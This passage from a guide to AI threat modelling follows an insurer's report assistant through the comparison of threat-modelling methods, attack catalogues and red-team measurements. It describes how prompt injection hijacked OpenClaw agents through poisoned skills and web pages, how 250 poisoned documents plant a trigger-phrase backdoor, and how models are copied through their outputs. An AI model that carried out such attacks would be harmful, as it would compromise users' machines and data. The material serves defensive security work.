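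LINDDUN was not designed for trained models. PriMod4AI, by Savaliya and colleagues, which supplied the format for the insurer's flow inventory, adds attacks that exploit what a model has learned. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a person's data was in the training set. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs private attributes from the model's outputs. Both attacks belong on the insurer's list because it fine-tunes on real correspondence, although an outsider who sees only finished reports would find them very hard to carry out.

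PriMod4AI uses language models to list threats. On a face-recognition system and a self-driving system, it reproduced 77.5% to 85.2% of the data-flow and threat-category pairs that an existing LINDDUN tool had flagged. No expert list existed for the added attacks, so the researchers compared the output of two language models, which agreed on 78% of the threats for one system and about 72% for the other. They also report chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 and 0.69, but those scores are higher than their formula can give for yes-or-no judgements with that much raw agreement. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

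### Three methods on one company's system

The most useful comparison for the insurer is by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, who tried three methods on a system much like the insurer's. The system belongs to a small company, and it reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Its diagram has 10 processes, 3 of which use language models, along with 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

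The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, found 337 candidate papers and narrowed them to eight methods. They chose ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and a framework for AI rented as a service (AIaaS). The AIaaS framework gives STRIDE-based threats for data, models, environment and processes. The researchers then compared each method's threats with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a list of common weaknesses compiled by a community of security practitioners. One of the ten, on weaknesses in stored text representations, did not apply to the system.

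| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway computing use) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply-chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling (passing on output unchecked) | No | No | No |
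| Excessive agency (more tools or permissions than the job needs) | No | No | No |
| System-prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The best two methods covered four of the nine applicable categories. The AIaaS framework missed prompt injection, a serious omission for a system that reads emails from strangers. It lists model poisoning but not data poisoning, so the researchers had to classify data poisoning as tampering.

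The gaps match parts of the insurer's map that need the most care. The PDF converter comes from volunteers, the lookup tool may have more access than it needs, and a handler under time pressure may trust a wrong draft. A team using any of the three methods would have to go through the OWASP list separately to add these threats.

Seven members of the company's development team then rated the methods on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on every question, including the one about the effort of regular use. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. The developers found prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information the most valuable threats to identify. They wanted templates, a short training session and a link to the system they already used to track work.

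The study covers one system at one company, where some of the researchers work. The developers read a summary of the results and never used the methods themselves, so their ratings of effort are guesses. The mapping to OWASP categories depended on the researchers' judgement, and they left a category blank when the match was unclear. They analysed only four processes closely tied to the language models, together with the data flowing in and out. This may have hidden some supply-chain threats, since software libraries and their suppliers don't normally appear in such flows. But the researchers found that none of the methods had symbols or threat lists for suppliers, so a wider analysis would probably have missed these threats too.

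### Missed threats and analyst time

People who use ordinary STRIDE also miss many threats. Over three successive years, Scandariato and colleagues gave a total of 57 master's students a digital publishing system to analyse. In the first two years, ten teams averaged 21 correct threats, 5 incorrect ones and 39 missed ones. Over the whole study, the teams missed 64% to 69% of the threats, and 19% to 24% of the threats they listed were wrong.

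The number of threats found varied widely between teams. One team found 53 correct threats and missed only 2, but it also listed 15 incorrect ones. Another found 8 correct threats. The teams that spent longer didn't find more. The students considered the method fairly easy and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

The teams found about 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, or one every 33 minutes. The rate fell to 0.9 when the researchers included write-up time, so a list of 40 would take about 44 person-hours. In the third year, on a more complex version of the system, the teams found only 0.5 per person-hour.

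The teams were made up of students, not professionals. The researchers counted a threat as missed if it applied to the system and was in Microsoft's catalogue but not in the team's report. This measures how thoroughly the teams used the catalogue, not how many attacks a real adversary would have found or how many threats the catalogue lacked.

Going through the diagram differently doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared teams that examined one symbol at a time with teams that examined each interaction between symbols, and found no significant difference in correctness or speed. Both groups listed fewer threats under repudiation and elevation of privilege than under the other four categories. The insurer should therefore give those two categories extra time, especially since the most dangerous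 use of its lookup tool belongs under elevation of privilege.

### Threat models drafted by language models

Listing threats manually takes half an hour or more per threat, so having a language model write the first draft could save time. *AegisShield* (2025) presents a tool that produced a complete threat model in under 10 minutes from a description of an application, compared with hours or days by hand. The comparison leaves out the time an expert needs to check the draft.

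The strongest results so far come from Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They gave two tools the diagrams and descriptions of two practice applications deliberately built with security flaws, then counted how many of the 70 known flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed. Their own tool, which uses GPT-5, covered 65. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from fixed rules, covered 39 and missed all 10 flaws in an AI customer-support feature. The gap is still large without those 10 flaws, at 55 against 39 out of 60.

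However, the researchers did not penalise irrelevant threats, so a tool that listed every imaginable attack would have scored 100%. They were also testing their own product, and for one application they combined two of its runs but used only one run of Microsoft's tool. Given only the diagram of that application, their tool covered 46 of 63 flaws and Microsoft's covered 35. The results are good evidence that a language model can suggest threats a fixed list lacks, but they give little indication of how much of the draft a reviewer would have to throw away.

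*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads an application's source code and drafts attack trees. On seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models rated the quality of the threats, trees and proposed defences between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system also matched attack steps to a catalogue of known techniques, but the panel judged only 29% of the matches defensible. A single request to the same underlying model produced a less complete set of threats, but each item was at least as good. The researchers, who all work for Amazon Web Services, say that experts must review the output before anyone relies on it.

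Other studies tested whether language models can put a threat under the right STRIDE heading. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five general models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on threats to 5G phone networks, and the best reached 72% accuracy. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) gave six 5G threats to eight small open models. Among models that gave one fixed answer per threat, the best got 26 of 36 yes-or-no labels right, compared with 22 for answering "no" every time. One very small model gave unusable answers for four of the six threats.

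Much stronger models have since replaced all of these. The task was also a poor test of usefulness, because a threat under the wrong heading is still on the list. Missing a threat is far worse, and only the comparison with known flaws tested for that.

### Choosing a method and checking the list

No study shows that one method is best, so a team should choose the one whose threat prompts match what it controls. A developer that trains its own models will get more from ADMIn or from Mauri and Damiani's method, because it has its own datasets and weights to protect. A company that rents a model gets less from ADMIn, as the small company in the comparison found. A deployer like the insurer could use STRIDE on its diagram, preferably with a tool that covers prompts and models, and then check the OWASP list for threats it missed. If the system handles personal data, the team should add LINDDUN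 and the attacks on trained models. For a system of many agents, dividing the diagram into layers first will probably save time.

A language model's draft list of threats works best when the team has already written its own, because the team can then see what the draft adds. People who start from a long and fluent document may stop thinking of threats once they have read it.

Many entries in a long list of threats may be useless. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team in industry used STRIDE and listed 27 threats. The researchers found 15 of them too vague to judge because the attack scenario or the weakness was missing, which left 12. A second team, using a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats, listed 13, and all were correct.

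The simplest check for padding is whether an entry would fit just as well in another company's threat model, as "An attacker could access sensitive data" would. A usable entry describes who acts, what access they have, what they do and what damage follows. An example is "A claimant puts an instruction in a PDF, and the draft he receives contains another customer's address", which could only apply to a system like the insurer's. The team should also merge entries that repeat the same threat for every arrow on the diagram.

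An incomplete threat list is hard to recognise, but a team can find some gaps by checking the list against its own map. It may find a trust boundary with no threats and no stated reason, an asset that never appears, or an adversary profile with no threats assigned to it. The departing engineer is an easy adversary to forget, and threats that arise when the system is retired are easy to miss if every listed threat concerns the system in use.

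Two people can also estimate how many threats they have missed by listing threats separately and comparing their lists. If one finds *a* threats, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Suppose a claims handler lists 20 threats, an engineer lists 24, and 16 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30, and they have found 28 between them, so they have missed about 2.

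The estimate is too low when both people overlook the same things. On the larger application, two runs of Adamov and colleagues' tool covered 54 and 52 flaws, with 48 in common and 58 in combination. The formula gives a total of 58.5, which suggests that the runs missed almost nothing, but the application had 63 known flaws. Both runs used the same language model and nearly the same documents. The handler and the engineer should do better because they know different parts of the business, but even close agreement between them would be weak evidence that the list is complete.

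## Using records of known attacks

Catalogues of known attacks describe what has happened to other organisations and what researchers have managed in tests, so they can include attacks the insurer's staff might not think of themselves. Most entries won't apply to any one system, so the team will spend most of its time ruling entries out.

### The structure of MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of what intruders do on ordinary computer networks. In autumn 2020 MITRE and Microsoft released a similar catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, with help from IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and others. It became ATLAS the following year.

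ATLAS has four kinds of entry:

- A tactic is something the attacker wants to achieve at one point in an attack, such as getting into the system or taking data out of it.
- A technique is a way of achieving it. One technique for taking data out is to make an AI agent send it through the agent's own email tool. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a defence, with links to the techniques it hinders.
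- A case study describes one attack as a sequence of techniques.

Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* describes the other two, which are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers how much access an attacker can get to a model, from sending it queries to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to test attacks on.

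MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also introduced a maturity label for techniques in September of that year. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. One confirmed incident is enough for "realized", and unreported attacks don't affect the label. The label therefore reflects the best available evidence that an attack works, but gives little indication of how common it is.

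MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques and 13 case studies in ATLAS at its launch. By September 2025, ATLAS had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, citing MITRE, gives 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques for August 2026. EC-Council, which certifies security staff, gives 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so anyone writing a threat model should record which release they used.

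Much of the recent growth in MITRE ATLAS concerns AI agents. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates and added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations, more than 20 case studies and a filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity. Seven new techniques came from MITRE's (2026) investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can browse the web and run commands on its user's computer.

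ATT&CK has begun to cover attacks on AI too. Version 20, which MITRE published on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026).

### Other catalogues

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used as a yardstick. Each entry is a type of weakness. Volunteers propose candidates and vote on which ten to keep, so the list reflects what practitioners worry about. It's short enough to read in an afternoon, but it can leave out a serious weakness if voters think ten others are worse. OWASP has a separate top ten for AI agents.

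Each entry in NIST's catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, is a class of attack with its own identifier. Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) appears under three headings because it can make a system unavailable, corrupt its output or expose private data, so counting the lines in the index would overstate the number of attacks. The classes come from published research, conversations with experts and the researchers' own work. NIST says they cover the "most widely studied and effective attacks", so a class can be included even if it has had no real victims.

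Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on AI agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. The draft refers to AI as "SI", for super intelligence. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that this is the Trump administration's term.

Incident databases record events rather than attack methods. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did, and its editors review each submission. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find such events in news reports, which captures more events with less checking. Many of these incidents had no attacker, so the databases are useful for finding failures such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy. They are less useful for understanding break-ins,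 because journalists rarely learn the technical details.

| Catalogue | What counts as an entry | Who checks it | Evidence of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique, or one attack written up as a case study | MITRE, with contributors from industry | Maturity label on techniques |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | A type of weakness | Volunteers, by discussion and vote | Examples in the text |
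| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack | The researchers, NIST's reviewers and public commenters | Discussed for some classes, with no label |
| AI Incident Database | A reported harm or near miss | Editors, mostly from press reports | Every entry is an alleged event, often without an attacker |
| OECD monitor | A harm or hazard in the news | Mainly software | As above |

### Four documented attacks

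In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant in a model's training text. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document contained ordinary text, then a short trigger phrase, then gibberish. A model that has learned this pattern produces gibberish when the trigger appears in its input and otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem.

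The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they planted the examples during fine-tuning. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

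The insurer's team had worked out that the dishonest claimant's 200 emails would be only 0.5% of a monthly upload, but that is no reassurance if the number of examples matters more than their share. The study doesn't show that 200 emails would be enough, though. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and the researchers could place the documents directly in the training text. A subtler aim, such as generous drafts for one customer, might need many more examples.

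Attackers can also hide instructions in software that the victim installs. OpenClaw's users extend the agent with "skills", which they download from a public registry. In a case that MITRE dates to 26 January 2026, researchers published a skill containing a hidden malicious prompt. When the agent ran the skill, the prompt led it to run code that the researchers had chosen on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited weaknesses in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and the registry recorded more than 4,000 downloads of it within an hour.

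Criminals have used the same registry. The security company Conscia reports a campaign of 341 malicious skills, 12% of the registry, most of which delivered a program that steals data from Macs. Its competitor Trellix describes attacks in which the skill tricked the user rather than the agent, for instance by asking for a fake companion tool. Model files can also carry malicious code, since some formats allow code that runs when someone loads the file. The insurer doesn't load model files, but it does install new versions of the PDF converter.

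MITRE's case studies include a demonstration of prompt injection during operation by the security company HiddenLayer. The researchers hid instructions in a web page that the AI agent OpenClaw read. The instructions imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model, so the model treated them as genuine and called a tool that runs commands without restriction. The resulting script added further instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the instructions a model receives before any other text. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server. The report assistant has no tool for running commands, but a sentence planted in a record's notes field could persist in a similar way.

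An attacker who can only query a model may still be able to copy it by sending it many inputs, saving its answers and training another model to reproduce them. MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, keeps a copy of the ATLAS entry on this technique. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used the technique in 2020 to copy commercial translation services, including Google's, and their copies translated about as well as the originals. They then used the copies to find sentences that caused bad translations, and some of those sentences caused errors in the real services too. AI developers have since accused competitors of training on their chatbots' answers, although outsiders have had little chance to check the evidence.

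### From catalogue entry to threat

The team can put each catalogue entry through four questions:

1. Does the vector exist here? There should be an arrow on the map by which the attack could arrive. The insurer's assistant doesn't process speech, so an attack on speech recognition has no way in.
2. Does any adversary in the written profiles have the access? Copying a model takes a large number of answers. The dishonest claimant sees only finished reports, and a handler has corrected those.
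3. Has anyone seen it in real attacks, or only in laboratories? The team should look for reports newer than the catalogue's label.
4. Would we notice it? Somebody should be able to name the log entry or the person that would reveal the attack.

The team can remove an entry that fails either of the first two questions, but should record the reason and what change would bring it back, such as a new chat window for customers. The team shouldn't remove an entry because of the other two questions. If an attack has been shown only in a laboratory, that is a reason to test it on the insurer's own system. If nobody would notice an attack, a lack of past cases at the company isn't evidence that it hasn't happened there.

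Official advice on detection is still limited. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its incident-response guide for AI and to examine what AI systems should log. Participants in the workshop behind these plans said that responders need to see into running systems and know which supplier is responsible for what. The insurer lacks both this visibility and this knowledge for the hosted model.

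The table below applies the four questions to three entries.

| Question | Indirect prompt injection | Data poisoning | Stealing passwords through an agent's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vector exist? | Yes: emails, PDFs and notes fields | Yes: the monthly upload of correspondence | Not in the live system: the lookup tool holds the database password and never passes it to the model |
| Who has the access? | All three adversaries | The engineer fully, the claimant through his own emails | Nobody, while that remains true |
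| Real attacks or laboratories? | Both | Mainly laboratories, for language models | "Demonstrated" in ATLAS |
| Would we notice? | Only if someone compared lookups with senders | Probably not for months | The database log would show a login from an unfamiliar machine |

Indirect prompt injection stays on the team's list of threats. Akamai's *What Is MITRE ATLAS and How Do Security Teams Use It?* explains that using it against an email assistant requires no special access, only a way to get text in front of the AI. In February 2026, MITRE's OpenClaw investigation labelled the technique "demonstrated", but Trellix reports that attackers are already using emails and documents to hijack OpenClaw agents. While answering the fourth question, the team finds a simple way to detect the attack. The log already contains the sender and customer number for each lookup, so a short script could flag every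 case where they don't match.

The team also keeps data poisoning, but as two threats, because poisoning by a claimant and poisoning by an engineer need different defences. In both cases, the handlers would probably mistake generous drafts for a change in the model's style. The team adds a note to test both threats before deciding how much to spend on defending against them.

The password entry, a 2026 addition to ATLAS, fails the first question, but while checking it, someone remembers that the test environment uses the live database password. The engineer who set up the environment had pasted the password into the assistant's instructions, where the model could read and repeat it. The team removes the password and records that the entry should return if anyone gives the live assistant a tool that handles passwords.

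### What the records leave out

Researchers publish attacks on systems they can test. All four of MITRE's OpenClaw case studies came from researchers, who could install the agent and experiment on it without needing permission. Nobody outside the insurer can do that with its report assistant. Researchers also look for new attacks, so papers on AI security are unlikely to cover a thief logging in with a stolen password, however often it happens.

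The catalogue's contents also depend on who contributes. In September 2025 MITRE added more than a dozen entries on AI agents after working with Zenity, a company that sells security for such agents. The entries may all be sound, but they reflect the contributor's expertise. Similarly, the rise from 66 techniques to 101 in about a year does not measure how much attacker activity has grown.

Victims often don't disclose attacks, and some never discover them. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security. Even an organisation with good records publishes only some of them. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The company left out others for which it lacked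 enough detail to assess the attacker's techniques.

Of these accounts, 67.3% used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network they had entered. These percentages cover only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could study. Attackers who split their work among several accounts, or whose requests looked like ordinary programming, are less likely to be included and may well behave differently. The attackers in this sample used AI against other targets, but records of attacks on AI systems have the same problem.

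Catalogues of observed attacks also cannot include a technique until someone has seen it in use. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes an attempt to list techniques that nobody has yet seen in use. PR3TACK's materials cite harmful methods that ATT&CK omitted, including one ransomware family's tactic of shutting down all of a victim's virtual machines. The framework prioritises techniques with working code over those based on reasoning or early research. This ordering is sensible, but PR3TACK is at version 0.1, and a list of plausible attacks can grow indefinitely.

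Accurate entries go out of date at different speeds. One OpenClaw case study describes a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer after the user clicked a link. Conscia says that version 2026.1.29 fixed it, so the flaw now threatens only people who haven't updated. Prompt injection has no such fix. A particular wording may stop working when the model changes, and the new model may be vulnerable to wordings that the old one resisted. The "realized" label doesn't show whether an attack still works, because it also covers attacks on models that have since been retired. The team should therefore record the model and date for each entry it keeps.

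### Records compared with intuition

For drawing up a list of threats, even a biased catalogue of attacks is probably better than intuition. People's intuitions often come from the same news stories and conference talks as the catalogues, but nobody can check the sources behind an intuition. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, says that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This claim is based on practitioners' experience rather than measurement. A proper test would compare how many later attacks had been listed by teams with and without a catalogue, and nobody seems to have run one. Still, a catalogue doesn't have to be very good to be worth reading, because an irrelevant entry takes up a few minutes of the team's time, while a missing one could lead to far greater harm.

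The reply is much weaker for estimating how likely an attack is. Suppose a catalogue contains 20 cases of prompt injection and 2 of employees tampering with training data. If one in five prompt injections becomes public but only one in 500 cases of tampering does, there were actually 100 prompt injections and 1,000 cases of tampering, so tampering was ten times as common even though it looked rarer. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, and counting more entries won't reveal them.

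Local knowledge can be better evidence in such a case. If the insurer's head of claims remembers three employees who falsified files in the past ten years, she has a count for a known workforce and period, which no public catalogue can offer. The count is small and may be incomplete, but it concerns the company's own staff.

The insurer should therefore use the catalogues to add threats, and never remove a threat just because the catalogues don't include it. The departing engineer stays on the list even if ATLAS has no case like hers. The team can also check how many of the company's last ten security incidents and fraud cases match an entry in any of the catalogues. If only three do, the team should give more time to the staff's own list than to another pass through ATLAS.

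## Measuring attack success from test data

A catalogue entry shows that an attack has worked somewhere. To learn how often it works on the report assistant, the insurer has to run authorised attacks on the assistant, which security staff call red teaming. Many red-teaming exercises aim only to prove that a leak is possible, and one success is enough for that. To measure how often attacks succeed, the team also has to record every attempt in the same form, including the failures.

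The result is an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. In the insurer's first test, the goal is to produce a draft that contains another customer's details.

### The fields of an attack record

An attack record describes one attempt. Each field allows a calculation that the team can't make without it.

| Field | Example entry | What the team can't work out without it |
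|---|---|---|
| System version | Assistant build 14, with the model version of 3 March | Whether a fix or a model update changed the rate |
| Vector | PDF attachment | Separate rates for emails, PDFs and notes fields |
| Catalogue identifier | NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection | Totals for one technique across several tests |
| Attacker's access | Can send emails, sees only finished reports | The rate for a particular adversary profile |
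| Tries allowed | 20 per scenario; this was the seventh | The chance of success for someone who keeps trying |
| Outcome | The draft contained a stranger's address | Any rate at all |
| Grader | Search program, version 2 | A correction for wrong verdicts |
| Severity | One address, one customer | A separate rate for serious leaks |

The outcome field causes the most trouble. Bug reports usually describe only successes, so 12 reports could come from 50 attempts or 50,000.

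The team should also number its scenarios and keep the full text of every email and draft, so that somebody can regrade the drafts later. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when attack success rates can support a comparison. The researchers had to run new experiments for their case study because the data logged in earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse.

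### From 12 leaks to a rate

The insurer's team fills the test environment with invented customers and writes 20 scenarios, such as a repair bill with a planted instruction on its last page. It sends 20 emails per scenario, 400 in all. A search program compares each draft with the test records and flags 12 drafts as leaks. These figures, like all the insurer's, are illustrative.

The observed rate is 12 ÷ 400 = 3%. Another 400 emails would probably give a slightly different number, so the team needs a range. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of attempts and *z* = 1.96:

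[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives an interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Halving the width would take roughly four times as many emails. Simpler formulas are less reliable for rare events. The next section covers the separate problems that arise when a test finds no leaks.

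The interval assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 12 leaks came from two of the 20 scenarios, the team would have learned a lot about those two but little about how common such weak points are. The estimated share of vulnerable scenarios would be 10%, with a Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%.

### Correcting for the grader

The search program also makes mistakes. It may miss an address that the model has reworded, or flag a street name that two customers share. To measure these errors, the team asks claims handlers to check a separate sample of drafts. The program catches 90% of real leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless drafts.

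Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the observed rate and the true one:

observed rate = (share of real leaks caught × true rate) + (share of harmless runs flagged × (1 − true rate))

Solving for the true rate gives (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%. The 400 drafts therefore probably contained about 9 real leaks. The program caught 8 of them and raised 4 false alarms. The same correction changes the interval to roughly 0.8% to 4.7%, assuming the program's error rates are known exactly.

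When leaks are rare, false alarms distort the estimate more than missed leaks do, because most drafts are harmless. If the program wrongly flagged 3% of harmless drafts, false alarms alone could account for all 12 flags. Reading 12 drafts takes only a few minutes, so a handler should check every flagged draft and a sample of the others.

A grader's errors can also differ from one system to another. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems whose true attack success rate is 50%. The grader is right 80% of the time on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which graders frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

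### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can send another email. If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For the insurer, a 2.2% chance per try gives about a 37% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. The ends of the corrected interval give 15% and 62%, so the test leaves a good deal of uncertainty about how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed.

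These figures concern drafts. The claimant receives the details only if a handler also sends the draft without noticing them. The estimate in the attack tree for that chance was 0.1, which would reduce the result for 20 emails to about 4%.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when targets differ. Suppose that 2 of the 20 scenarios leak 22.5% of the time and the other 18 never do. The average is still about 2.2%, but at least one of 20 tries will almost always succeed in the two weak scenarios, and none will in the rest. An attacker who doesn't know which scenarios are weak and picks a scenario at random has about a 10% chance of success, not the 37% the formula gives.

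Published results contain the same pattern. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 against an automated attacker for the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. The attacker had 200 tries in each scenario. In these results, from July 2026, the model reasoned before acting and had no extra safeguards:

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken at least once |
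|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The two rates per attempt are almost equal, but the successes are distributed very differently across scenarios. If attempts were independent and all coding scenarios equally vulnerable, 200 attempts on each at a 0.56% success rate would break about 27 of the 40 (67%), but the attacker broke only 13. In the computer-use test, the roughly 15 successes all came from a single scenario. The 0.54% rate would badly understate the risk to a company whose product resembled that scenario.

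An attacker who learns between tries has the opposite effect and makes the formula's answer too low. If the dishonest claimant learned from his first ten emails to use a wording that worked 8% of the time, his chance over 20 emails would rise from 37% to about 65%. How quickly an attacker learns depends on his access. The claimant sees only finished reports, so he gets little feedback. The departing engineer can read the logs and would know the result of every try.

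The team can replace the formula with a direct count of how many of its 20 scenarios leaked at least once in 20 tries. This count reflects the variation between scenarios, as well as the testers' learning if they may change their emails as they go. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* shows how far the formula can be from measured rates. Against that older model, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time at the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. The formula would have predicted about 38% for ten tries, which is close, but 99% for 100.

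### Large public tests

The insurer can afford 400 attempts, but public competitions produce far more, and some of their scenarios involve systems like the report assistant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

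Direct attacks, typed into the chat, succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks, hidden in material the agent read. The gap was wider for getting an agent to take a forbidden action, where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. The insurer's claimant can only attack indirectly, so systems like the insurer's were exposed to the more successful kind of attack, at least with the models of early 2025.

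An automated grader judged each case first, and human experts reviewed appeals. Participants had little reason to appeal a success, so human review probably corrected missed successes more often than false ones.

Another exercise was part of a NIST pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Any adult living in the United States could join the online event in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts or produce nonsensical plans, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The exercise used three language models.

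Kennedy and colleagues give no success rates. They wanted people from many backgrounds to find kinds of failure that a developer's own staff might overlook, and they asked participants to produce as many bad outputs as possible, so their exercise is more useful for listing threats than for measuring them. It also covered ordinary errors, such as impossible travel plans, which security competitions usually leave out.

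Gray Swan's later competition comes closest to the insurer's situation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply. In one scenario, a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

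Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini failed in all 37. Agents that used tools such as email and shopping services were the most vulnerable, with attacks succeeding 4.82% of the time (95% interval 4.68% to 4.96%). The interval is narrow because there were many attempts, but it doesn't account for the few skilled participants who contributed a disproportionate share of the successes.

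Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on what one such attack can achieve, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. The claimant would have to guess both. But real attackers can adapt over several exchanges, which the competition didn't allow.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Developers now use the collected attacks to test new models. When Anthropic ran 1,130 of them, they succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first try and 2.0% within 15 tries against Claude Opus 5. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 tries for OpenAI's newer model.

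These are large improvements on the models of 2025, but they come from tests on collected attacks, which have a particular weakness.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test reuses a set of known attacks. It is easy to run and repeat, so it is a good way to check whether an update has made a system worse. It is much less useful for predicting how the system will withstand a determined attacker, because the attacks in the set worked against earlier systems, and developers have had time to train against them or similar ones. A determined attacker can study a new defence and change the attack.

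In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero when first reported, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that rely on the wording or layout of the prompt, attack success rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adapted ones.

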